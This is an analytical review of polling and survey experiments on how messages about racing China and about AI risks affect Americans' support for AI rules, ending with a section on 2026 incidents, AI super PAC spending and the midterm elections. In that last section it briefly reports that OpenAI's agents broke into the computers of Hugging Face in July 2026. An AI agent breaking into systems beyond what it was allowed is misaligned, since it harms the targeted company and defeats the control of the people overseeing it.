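Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most direct test of this kind in 2018. The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, published it in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* in January 2019. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and kept 2,000, chosen to match the adult population in gender, age, race and education, according to the center's *Appendix A*.

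All 2,000 people read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group read nothing else. Each of the other three groups read an additional text:

- The nationalism group read that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project and said China was on a path to "getting there first".
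- The war risks group read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, which could set off an automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk called national competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common humanity group read the same warning about escalation, word for word, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

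Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The percentages below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. The remaining people were neutral or didn't know.

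| Group | People | Invest more in military AI: agree | Disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalism text is the closest of the three to what politicians say about China, and it had no clear effect. People who read it were, if anything, slightly less keen on military AI than the control group. But everyone, including the control group, had read about an arms race with China, so the experiment can show only what each extra text added to that rivalry narrative, not the effect of the narrative itself.

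Zhang and Dafoe reported one effect, a 27% reduction in average agreement with military investment among people who read the war risks text. The percentage makes the change look larger than it was because of how they scored the answers, from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". The average was about 0.61 in the control group and about 0.45 among those who read the text. If they had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5%. The share of people who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by 6.

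Even this effect may be due to chance. With three texts and two statements, there were six comparisons. If none of the texts had any effect, about one such experiment in four would still produce at least one result significant at the 5% level. Another reason for doubt is that the common humanity text contained the same warning about escalation but hardly changed views on military spending. Musk's words may explain the difference, since he blamed the competition between nations, while Hawking spoke about AI in general and ended more hopefully.

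### Do warnings need to explain the trade-off?

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who want to warn the public about an arms race must explain why a country could not easily have both an arms buildup and cooperation. They had noticed that many respondents did not see the two as alternatives. The correlation between answers about military AI and answers about cooperation was only −0.05. A person who doesn't think that an arms buildup makes cooperation harder can believe a warning about war and still want the buildup.

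This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because none of the texts explained the trade-off. Zhang and Dafoe left that to future research. They found that people in the war risks group were more likely than the control group to treat the statements as alternatives, but the correlation was only −0.12, compared with −0.06 in the control group, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. With about 500 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

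More people agreed than disagreed with each statement, even though both also mentioned a downside. Either a single clause was too little to explain the tension between the two policies, or some people understood it and wanted both. Wanting both is coherent, since Ronald Reagan built up the American arsenal and then signed a treaty to reduce it.

The 2018 setting is now very dated. ChatGPT would not be released for another four years, the United States had not yet cut off China's access to advanced chips, and the questionnaire gave OpenAI as an example of a non-profit research organization. Musk now runs a company that builds frontier AI, so readers might be more suspicious of his motives than they were then.

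Americans also seem to have become more convinced that China is ahead. In a separate experiment in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half the respondents to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese research. Of those asked about American research, 46% rated it above average or best in the world, compared with 53% of those asked about Chinese research. By June 2026, far more Americans thought China was ahead than thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center.

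### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment since 2019 that randomly assigns people a message about racing China and then measures their support for AI rules. This is a serious gap, because politicians and companies use that message to argue against such rules.

Some experiments come close to testing rivalry messages. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries that varied the features of AI rules but did not mention a rival. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants a message about AI's environmental benefits, which made them less supportive of regulation. A short text can therefore weaken support for AI rules, though this one was not about China.

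*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes an online experiment that reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of the technological split between the two countries, including their competition in AI. The reminders made people more willing to share their personal data. Giving up some privacy to help one's country compete is similar to accepting weaker AI safety rules for the same reason, but people who share their data take on the risk themselves, whereas weaker safety rules put everyone at risk.

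### Warnings from either party

Political scientists have more often tested warnings about China in general. In a 2019 experiment, published in 2021, Rachel Myrick examined whether an outside threat would bring Democrats and Republicans together. She gave Americans a summary of an official assessment of foreign threats and attributed it either to the Trump administration or to nonpartisan experts. Reading about the threat did not make Democrats and Republicans like each other more, and there were signs that attributing the summary to the Trump administration pushed their policy views further apart.

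Yeung and Xu repeated her experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023, when Joe Biden was president. One group read nothing. The others read a warning, attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, that China was building a military to offset American power, stealing technology through its spies, and using subsidies to give its companies an advantage. They then wrote down what they thought of the warning.

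Yeung and Xu then measured support for four policies on a five-point scale: more military spending, less scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial help for American companies in strategic industries. In all 24 comparisons (three messengers, four policies and two parties), support was higher among people who had read a warning than among those who had read nothing. Even Democrats who read Trump's warning and Republicans who read Biden's became more hawkish. One strong Democrat wrote that they did not trust much from the Trump administration but found this report credible.

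The gap between the parties hardly changed. Trump's warning may have widened the gap on military spending by 0.20 points on the five-point scale, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Biden's warning narrowed the gap on scientific exchange by 0.24 points (p = 0.03), because it moved Democrats more. Yeung and Xu checked 12 such gaps, so one or two results of this size could be chance. Like Myrick, they found that the warnings did not make members of the two parties like each other more.

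The warnings also did not significantly increase participants' belief that China was a threat, which is odd if that belief changed their views on policy. Most participants may have already held it and only needed a reminder. The writing task may also have strengthened the effect, since the group that read nothing had no writing task.

Yeung and Xu think their result differs from Myrick's because both parties had grown more worried about China between 2019 and 2023. People had little reason to reject the other party's warning if their own leaders were saying the same thing, as Zaller's theory of opinion would also predict. Schwartz and Tierney found that a vivid account of the Chinese threat reduced hostility between Democrats and Republicans, but only when participants also learned that leaders of both parties agreed about it.

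### Giving up liberties

A government that warns of a foreign enemy may ask citizens to accept surveillance or censorship. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to accept such restrictions when the warning comes from their own side. In October 2023, its 3,281 participants all read that China was expanding its military influence, spying on Americans, and able to disrupt American power grids. Only the source varied, between a nonpartisan, a Democratic-leaning and a Republican-leaning think tank. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate six measures, such as banning some social media platforms and letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security.

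In the sample as a whole, the party label made no significant difference to any of the six answers, and the largest gap was about 0.13 points. The label's effect differed between Democrats and Republicans on a few answers, but not in a consistent pattern. As bin Oslan expected, a warning from a Democratic-leaning think tank lowered Republicans' support for banning platforms and for inspecting social media posts by about 0.4 points relative to Democrats. But a warning from a Republican-leaning think tank also lowered Republicans' relative support for letting the president ignore the Court, by 0.44 points. Biden was president at the time, and bin Oslan suggests that people may resist giving power to a leader from the other party, whoever issues the warning.

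Everyone in his experiment read a warning, so it compares messengers and cannot show whether fear of China makes people give up liberties. A think tank is also a weaker elite cue than a president.

### Attitudes to Asian Americans

Rivalry messages may also harm people with no connection to the Chinese government. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a Stanford University study of CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020, finds that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often described threats to the United States, while CNN more often described threats to other countries and international institutions.

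The researchers then used a national survey and a preregistered experiment to study the effects of such stories. The survey alone would have been weak evidence, because people who already resent Asian Americans may prefer alarming news about China. In the experiment, people who saw stories about a Chinese threat became more hawkish and more resentful of Asian Americans, especially if they were Republicans. The effect did not depend on whether the story described a threat to the United States or to another country.

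A politician who wants only to criticize Beijing could therefore still make life harder for Asian Americans. The threats in these stories were not specifically about AI, but a story about a Chinese AI threat would probably be no safer.

### A poll that asked twice

A poll by America's New Majority Project asked the same people about AI development before and after they considered the threat from China. At first, 66% wanted limits on rapid development and 19% wanted the fastest possible development. Support for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points the second time.

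Some of that rise might have happened without any mention of China. People often answer the same question differently a few minutes later, particularly if they have not thought about it before. If one person in ten in each camp changed sides, about 7 points would move from limits to speed and only 2 points the other way, because many more people had chosen limits at first. Support for speed would then rise by about 5 points even if the mention of China had persuaded no one.

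Some respondents may also have guessed why the question was repeated, because other questions in the survey made the reason easy to guess. One asked whether the Chinese Communist Party's leadership in AI would be a greater danger than rapid American development. Another asked whether people trusted the party to keep an agreement, and 74% said they did not.

A control group would solve both problems if its members answered the question twice with something unrelated in between. If their support for speed also rose by 5 points, only 9 points of the increase could be attributed to the message about China. The pollster could more simply ask everyone once, after showing the message to half of them, so that nobody would have a first answer to revise.

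The poll does not necessarily contradict Zhang and Dafoe, whose nationalism text had no clear effect. Their control group had read about China's AI spending, so they may have already reacted to the message that the poll introduced between its two questions. The surveys also asked about different things, and someone can want more military AI and still want companies to develop it carefully.

### What carries over to AI

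On this evidence, a warning about China probably makes Americans more willing to act against China, at least for a short time. A president who wants more money for military AI or fewer Chinese students in American laboratories can expect such a warning to help somewhat. The experiments do not show that it would also make people accept weaker safety rules at home, because none of the policies Yeung and Xu tested required Americans to accept more risk from their own companies.

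Fear of China can be a reason for more regulation. Two of the measures in bin Oslan's experiment, banning platforms and inspecting posts, restricted technology in the name of national security, and average support was above the middle of his scale. A voter who fears Chinese spies might also want strict security rules for American AI laboratories to prevent theft of their models.

Democrats and Republicans also probably would not react to an AI warning in the same way. Yeung and Xu found that the views of both parties' supporters shifted in parallel on a subject where the parties already agreed, but they caution that the result may not hold where the parties disagree. Democrats and Republicans may both regard China as a threat, but Pew's survey found that Republicans care much more about American leadership in AI. Democrats may hear Trump's talk of winning as an excuse for favoring AI companies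 and become no more willing to race.

Yeung and Xu thought Biden's warnings might be especially credible because Democrats have a reputation for being softer on foreign rivals. By the same logic, a hawkish Republican might be especially persuasive when he plays down the Chinese threat or defends an agreement. They suggested this as a subject for future research. Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" with Xi could be such a case, and an experiment on AI could test the idea by attributing the same proposal for guardrails to Trump, to a Democrat or to nobody.

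### Durability and rival arguments

Zhang and Dafoe, Yeung and Xu, and bin Oslan each measured people's opinions in the same survey that showed them the message. Their results therefore apply to the minutes after a warning, but a voter may hear one months before voting.

Other kinds of persuasion can last longer. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation. Traditional political advertisements had about a quarter of that effect on average, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Across the American, Canadian and Polish elections in the study, roughly a third of the chatbots' effect remained more than a month later.

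A paragraph about China is much less engaging than a conversation that responds to a person's objections, so its effect may fade faster. But politicians constantly repeat the rivalry narrative, which could renew the effect. The repetition could also mean that most people have heard the message so often that reading it once more changes little.

Outside experiments, people also hear the rivalry message alongside other arguments. The Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,017 voters who chose between pairs of arguments for building data centers. They chose the jobs argument in 65% of the pairs that included it, and the AI arms race argument in 40%. These results show which arguments people find more appealing, but not whether either changed anyone's mind. In an earlier test of similar arguments, the Rainey Center also found that economic arguments did better,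 but judged that the argument about China still mattered and was worth combining with them.

In *Views of AI and data centers*, the progressive polling group Navigator Research tested two replies to the argument that more data centers would boost the economy, create jobs and keep the country competitive with China. A reply that accepted more building but called for protections for consumers and the environment had a net score of +44, while one that called for slowing or stopping construction scored +4. The China claim was only one part of the argument, so the scores don't show how well people resist that claim alone.

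The result still fits the polls in which most Americans want both safety rules and a lead over China. It also complicates Zhang and Dafoe's advice that campaigners explain that the country may have to choose between an arms buildup and cooperation. Navigator's respondents preferred the reply that let them avoid choosing between growth and protection.

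## Experiments on risk messages and on the rules people prefer

Voters hear speeches about beating China, but they also hear that AI will cure diseases, take their jobs or kill everyone. Researchers have tested how these other messages change opinion. The results are relevant to the rivalry narrative because fear of the technology can counteract fear of the rival.

### Articles about benefits and risks

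Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen surveyed Americans in May 2024 and published the results in the journal Science Communication in 2025. A control group of 1,330 people read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Another 829 read the definition and a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. A further 877 read an article of similar length on what could go wrong in the same areas. On education, for example, the first article said AI would personalize learning, and the second warned that students might not learn to write. The table gives the average change from the control group.

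| Answer on a scale from 1 to 7 | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

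The article on risks changed people's views of AI at least twice as much as the article on benefits. But it affected support for regulation much less than support for AI itself. Many Americans already wanted regulation, which left less room for an increase. The article on risks also slightly reduced trust in science in general, which campaigners may not want.

A shorter message may have much less effect. In an experiment published in 2021, Bingaman and colleagues used a single sentence and a picture. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% among those who saw a hopeful one and 55% among those who saw one that mentioned the end of humanity. Palm and her colleagues used longer articles that combined several arguments, so they could not tell which argument had the effect.

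The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. Nobody in the control group could be removed for this reason, so the remaining article readers may have been more careful, on average, than the control group.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for some critics' argument that warnings about human extinction distract politicians from the harm AI is already doing. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

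Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, distracts people from AI's present harms. They found that it made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses this result, notes that it does not settle whether institutions are distracted. A regulator with few inspectors has to choose how to divide them between the two dangers.

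The result may not extend to fear of China. People worried about extinction and people worried about biased software can both support stricter rules, but someone who also worries about losing to China may have to decide which fear matters more.

### A ranking by advocates

People can become more concerned without acting. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They are advocates who want the public to demand rules on AI, and they worry about extinction themselves.

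An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages about AI risks, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

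This method ranks messages well because people cannot call all of them compelling, but it cannot measure whether any message changes behavior. If all 18 messages doubled the number of people who wrote to Congress, one would still rank last. The study had no control group that read no messages, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not record whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative afterwards.

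Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can also lower its average. In the mental health theme, one message described AI as a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score would have been about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

Their focus groups give another reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore do best in a comparison of messages but lead people to retrain rather than protest.

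Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine dangers unconnected to their own lives, but they did not test these explanations. They also anticipate the objection that the film *The Day After* succeeded in warning people about nuclear war. They reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone knew about Hiroshima, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But the film seems to have changed few Americans' views on arms policy, so it may not have been that successful.

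### Focus groups before and after a real accident

By August 2026 campaigners could cite a real accident. The research firm Engagious was seeking an argument for AI safety rules that would persuade both conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which participants used dials to register their reactions to a script.

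In the first round, held in late July, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

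That is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide. The firm gives no participant numbers or scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. Any of these changes, or a difference between the people in the two rounds, could have contributed to the result. A better test would have randomly assigned people to hear about either the executives or the accident on the same day.

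Participants in the first round supported all six proposed measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The final list included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, a "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general.

Conservatives were also more concerned than liberals about China. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. There were too few of them to represent American conservatives, but their reasoning illustrates how a person who thinks China will cheat or race ahead can want a treaty for that reason. Politicians who warn about China seldom mention this.

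### Why AI was slow to become a party issue

The main Italian, American and German parties rarely mentioned AI in their programs for the national elections of 2022, 2024 and 2025 respectively, and their leaders rarely mentioned it on Facebook from 2020 onward. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why AI drew so little political attention when earlier machines had provoked riots and political conflict. They ran a preregistered experiment on 11,418 people in the three countries, finishing just before the November 2024 US presidential election.

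A control group of 3,304 people read no political statement. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of three short speeches by an invented politician:

- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and keep the country at the cutting edge.
- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
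- The balanced speech called the effects uncertain and promised to do both.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They could also offer to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. The first column of figures below shows the control group's answers, and the others show the change in percentage points after each speech.

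| Answer | Control group | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The speeches changed what people wanted from politicians, but none made people significantly more willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue makes voters harder to mobilize. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced speeches, but not for the pessimistic one. The drop is clearest in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each reduced willingness to sign by about 5 points. In Germany and Italy the drops were between 1 and 3 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The differences between countries may be due to chance, but the German and Italian results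 alone provide little evidence that the speeches discouraged people from signing.

The speeches tended to pull people away from the view they already held. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention mainly among pessimists, while the pessimistic speech raised worries about jobs mostly among optimists. This makes AI an awkward issue for a party that wants to divide voters into two angry camps. The researchers measured such division with a simple formula:

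polarization = 4 × share of optimists × share of pessimists

The polarization measure is 1 if half the people are in each camp and 0 if either camp is empty. Of the participants who had a view before the speeches, about 16% were optimists and 52% were pessimists, which gives 4 × 0.16 × 0.52, or about 0.33. When the researchers applied the same formula to the petitions people chose, the balanced speech lowered polarization by about 0.10 compared with the control group, the optimistic speech lowered it by 0.04, and the pessimistic speech raised it by 0.01. A politician who wanted to divide voters would therefore have gained almost nothing from any of the speeches.

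People's offers to sign a petition are also a poor guide to whether they will sign. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only 320 people, or 3%, did so on the website. Just over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect of the speeches on policy views.

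Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties avoided AI because most voters held moderate views and nobody knew who would win or lose from the technology. They think parties were probably right to wait.

Later events fit only part of this account. By the elections of November 2026, campaigners were spending heavily on AI and many voters called it an important issue. The high demand for intervention in 2024 made this change possible, but the experiment gave no reason to expect it so soon. It tested speeches about jobs, while voters in 2026 reacted to issues such as data centers and accidents. The finding on polarization has held up better, since worry about AI and opposition to data centers both cross party lines.

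The invented politician had no party and did not mention China. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when voters learn that their own party has taken a side, which is when Zaller's theory predicts that opinion will divide. It also cannot show whether a speech about beating China would have done better than one about productivity.

### How to read a choice between two sets of rules

None of these studies made people choose between complete proposals for regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the Swedish political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, reports a conjoint experiment that did. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A pair might look like this:

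| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Technology firms | Government authorities |
| Where the rules apply | National level | International level |

The features varied at random, so safety proposals and innovation proposals had the same mix of other features on average. If people chose the safety proposals more often, it must have been because of their purpose.

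Lundgren and Tallberg report that people chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when its purpose was safety (56%) than when it was innovation (44%). The other features mattered much less. People preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, by about 3 points each.

Adding these effects gives an estimate of how often each proposal would win. Across all seven countries, a proposal for national rules, written by the government to promote innovation, would win about 44% of its comparisons. Changing the purpose to safety adds 12.5 points and letting companies write the rules subtracts 2.9, so Proposal 1 would win about 53%. Making the 44% proposal international adds 2.9 points, so Proposal 2 would win about 47%. On average, then, people would accept rules written by companies, which they liked less than government rules, to get rules about safety.

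The 12 points describe choices between proposals, not a lead among voters. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. When that purpose was safety, a safety proposal was certain to win exactly half the time, which pulls the average towards 50%. Without the same-purpose pairs, the safety proposal won about 61% of the time. That figure is also a share of choices, so it could come from a few people who always chose safety or from many who leaned slightly towards it.

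About 39% of participants failed an attention check by not following an instruction to ignore a question about their news sources and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". But the check was demanding, and the results were much the same, or slightly stronger, among those who passed.

The preference for safety was at least as strong for military AI as for the other uses, with a gap of almost 14 points. Before comparing the military proposals, participants read that AI could bring a battlefield advantage as well as risks. Their preference for safety therefore counts against the idea that people give up on safety as soon as they think about war. But nobody told them that a particular enemy would gain the advantage if their country held back.

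People with a university-level education, a high income and a professional or managerial job also favored safety, but their preference was 8.5 points weaker than that of people with none of these. Political leaders mostly come from the first group, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

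### National or international rules

The seven countries agreed more about the purpose of the rules than about who should make them.

| Country | Average support for regulating AI, from 1 to 7 | Preferred purpose | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
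| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, but not statistically significant | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The preference for safety in India is uncertain partly because few people with little education answered the survey. The researchers gave those who did extra weight, so some counted as much as 17 average respondents. Without the weights, the preference for safety was statistically significant in both India and China.

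China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries whose people did not prefer international rules. We would expect this if rivalry shapes opinion. People in a leading country may think international rules would make it lose an advantage or that its rival would ignore them. People in Brazil have no lead to protect and may see international rules as their only way to influence American and Chinese companies. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the pattern to research on trade and the environment, where people's preferences also reflect their country's competitive position.

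But the experiment randomized the features of proposals, not people's nationality. It can therefore identify the effect of the word "international" within China, but it can't establish why that effect differs from the one in Brazil, because the two countries also differ in wealth, government, media and much else. With only two leading powers in the comparison, many other explanations fit equally well.

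Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government over companies. They may trust their own government more than a foreign body on any subject, or they may think favoring it is the safer answer. The United States is a large country with a long tradition of guarding its independence, so Americans might be just as lukewarm about international rules for medicines or fishing.

The American result may also reflect a split between people who want international rules and people who want national ones, rather than indifference. The Fox News poll of May 2026 suggests a split, since Democrats mostly wanted to coordinate with other countries and Republicans mostly wanted to act alone. Rivalry with China could explain the Republican answers, but so could a general dislike of international bodies.

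If rivalry explains the pattern, it seems to have affected Americans' views on who should make the rules more than their views on what the rules should do. Americans' preference for safety over innovation was among the strongest of the seven countries, even though their government has spent years telling them they are in a race. This counts against politicians' claim that the public wants speed, but less against the claim that the public does not want foreigners to write American rules.

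To test the rivalry explanation, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the American participants that China was close to overtaking the United States, then see whether support for international rules fell in that group. They could also state in each proposal whether China had agreed to the same rules and whether inspectors could check compliance. An American who rejects rules that bind only the United States and its friends might accept the same rules if they also bound China, as the conservative men in Engagious' focus groups did.

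## Incidents, money and votes in the United States in 2026

In 2026 Americans learned about AI's dangers from real events as well as from texts that researchers showed them in experiments, and in November they voted. The effects of real events are harder to isolate than those of a message in an experiment.

### The break-in and the September warnings

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, several executives and employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, publicly warned about the technology they were building.

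Nobody appears to have published a poll that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after either event. The closest is an AP-NORC comparison, which found that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's environmental impact, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). That comparison can't isolate the effect of either event, because many other things happened that year and it measured concern about the environment, not about agents breaking into companies' computers.

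The break-in probably had little effect on the general public at first, since most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it.

Polls reported in September 2026 differed on which party had the advantage on AI. On 15 September, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage. On 29 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, and that independents were siding with Democrats on AI. Trump had dismissed guardrails by 14 September, but these polls don't establish that his refusal lost his party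 its lead on the issue. The three pollsters asked different questions of different samples, and their results might have differed just as much if they had all polled on the same day.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, is more useful because it shows whether Trump's supporters had adopted his position. Among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation in AI and 18% put innovation first. While 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, 40% approved of his AI policy. Only 18% disapproved of the policy, and 42% were not sure. Another 28% thought Trump himself put safety first, so they had apparently not received the elite cue, in Zaller's terms.

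### Two networks of super PACs

Two networks of super PACs with opposite aims spent the most on AI policy. One of them, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

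Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to counter it. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that none of it go to elections. The condition restricts how Anthropic's money is used, but by paying for the nonprofit's other work, the gift may let other donors' money go to campaigns.

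Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large sum, attacked candidates who favored regulating the industry and rewarded allies in both parties. A super PAC like this can influence even lawmakers it spends nothing on, because they know how it treated others, and that influence would not appear in campaign spending records.

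The networks' largest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

Both sides could draw the wrong lesson from Bores's defeat. The network opposing him spent only about half as much as the network supporting him, so money alone did not decide the race. Nor did voters choose an opponent of regulation, since Lasher, the winner, had also campaigned on AI safety. The race is still a warning to other state lawmakers that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

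### How much they spent

Press reports give totals from about $50 million to $79 million, mostly because they counted different things.

| Report | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge, 29 October | The two networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, 3 November | The two networks' super PACs, in nearly 50 races | More than $50 million |
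| Stan, 5 November, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle | $79 million |

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. Adding this to Sledge's figure for the primaries gives about $61 million. The remaining $18 million of the tracker's total would have to come from Public First's spending after the primaries and from any other groups the tracker counts. Curi's figure is a minimum, so it contradicts neither of the others. Sledge reports that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million on the Bores race, while Stan reports about $23 million. Rounding and late filings could explain the difference.

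Elon Musk, by far the biggest donor in the midterms, gave more than $400 million, much more than even the largest of these totals. His money supported Republicans such as Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and was not part of the contest between the two networks.

### Away from contested races, and away from AI

After the primaries the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, according to Stan. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million, nearly half of the $10 million, to support the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

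Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center construction. On this view, they withdrew because their support had become a burden to candidates. They may also have wanted access to lawmakers, which donors get most reliably by supporting people who are certain to win. That motive would apply even if the public loved AI. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which fits Claypool's explanation better.

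It was a bad year for Republicans. Most of those whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but if voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, the Republicans on Public First's side should have done noticeably better.

Curi reported that the two networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. They therefore can't have relied much on the China argument, although companies had used it for years to oppose regulation in Washington. One reason may be that voters in the Rainey Center's survey preferred arguments about jobs to arguments about an AI arms race. The networks may also have seen no benefit in reminding voters of a technology that many disliked.

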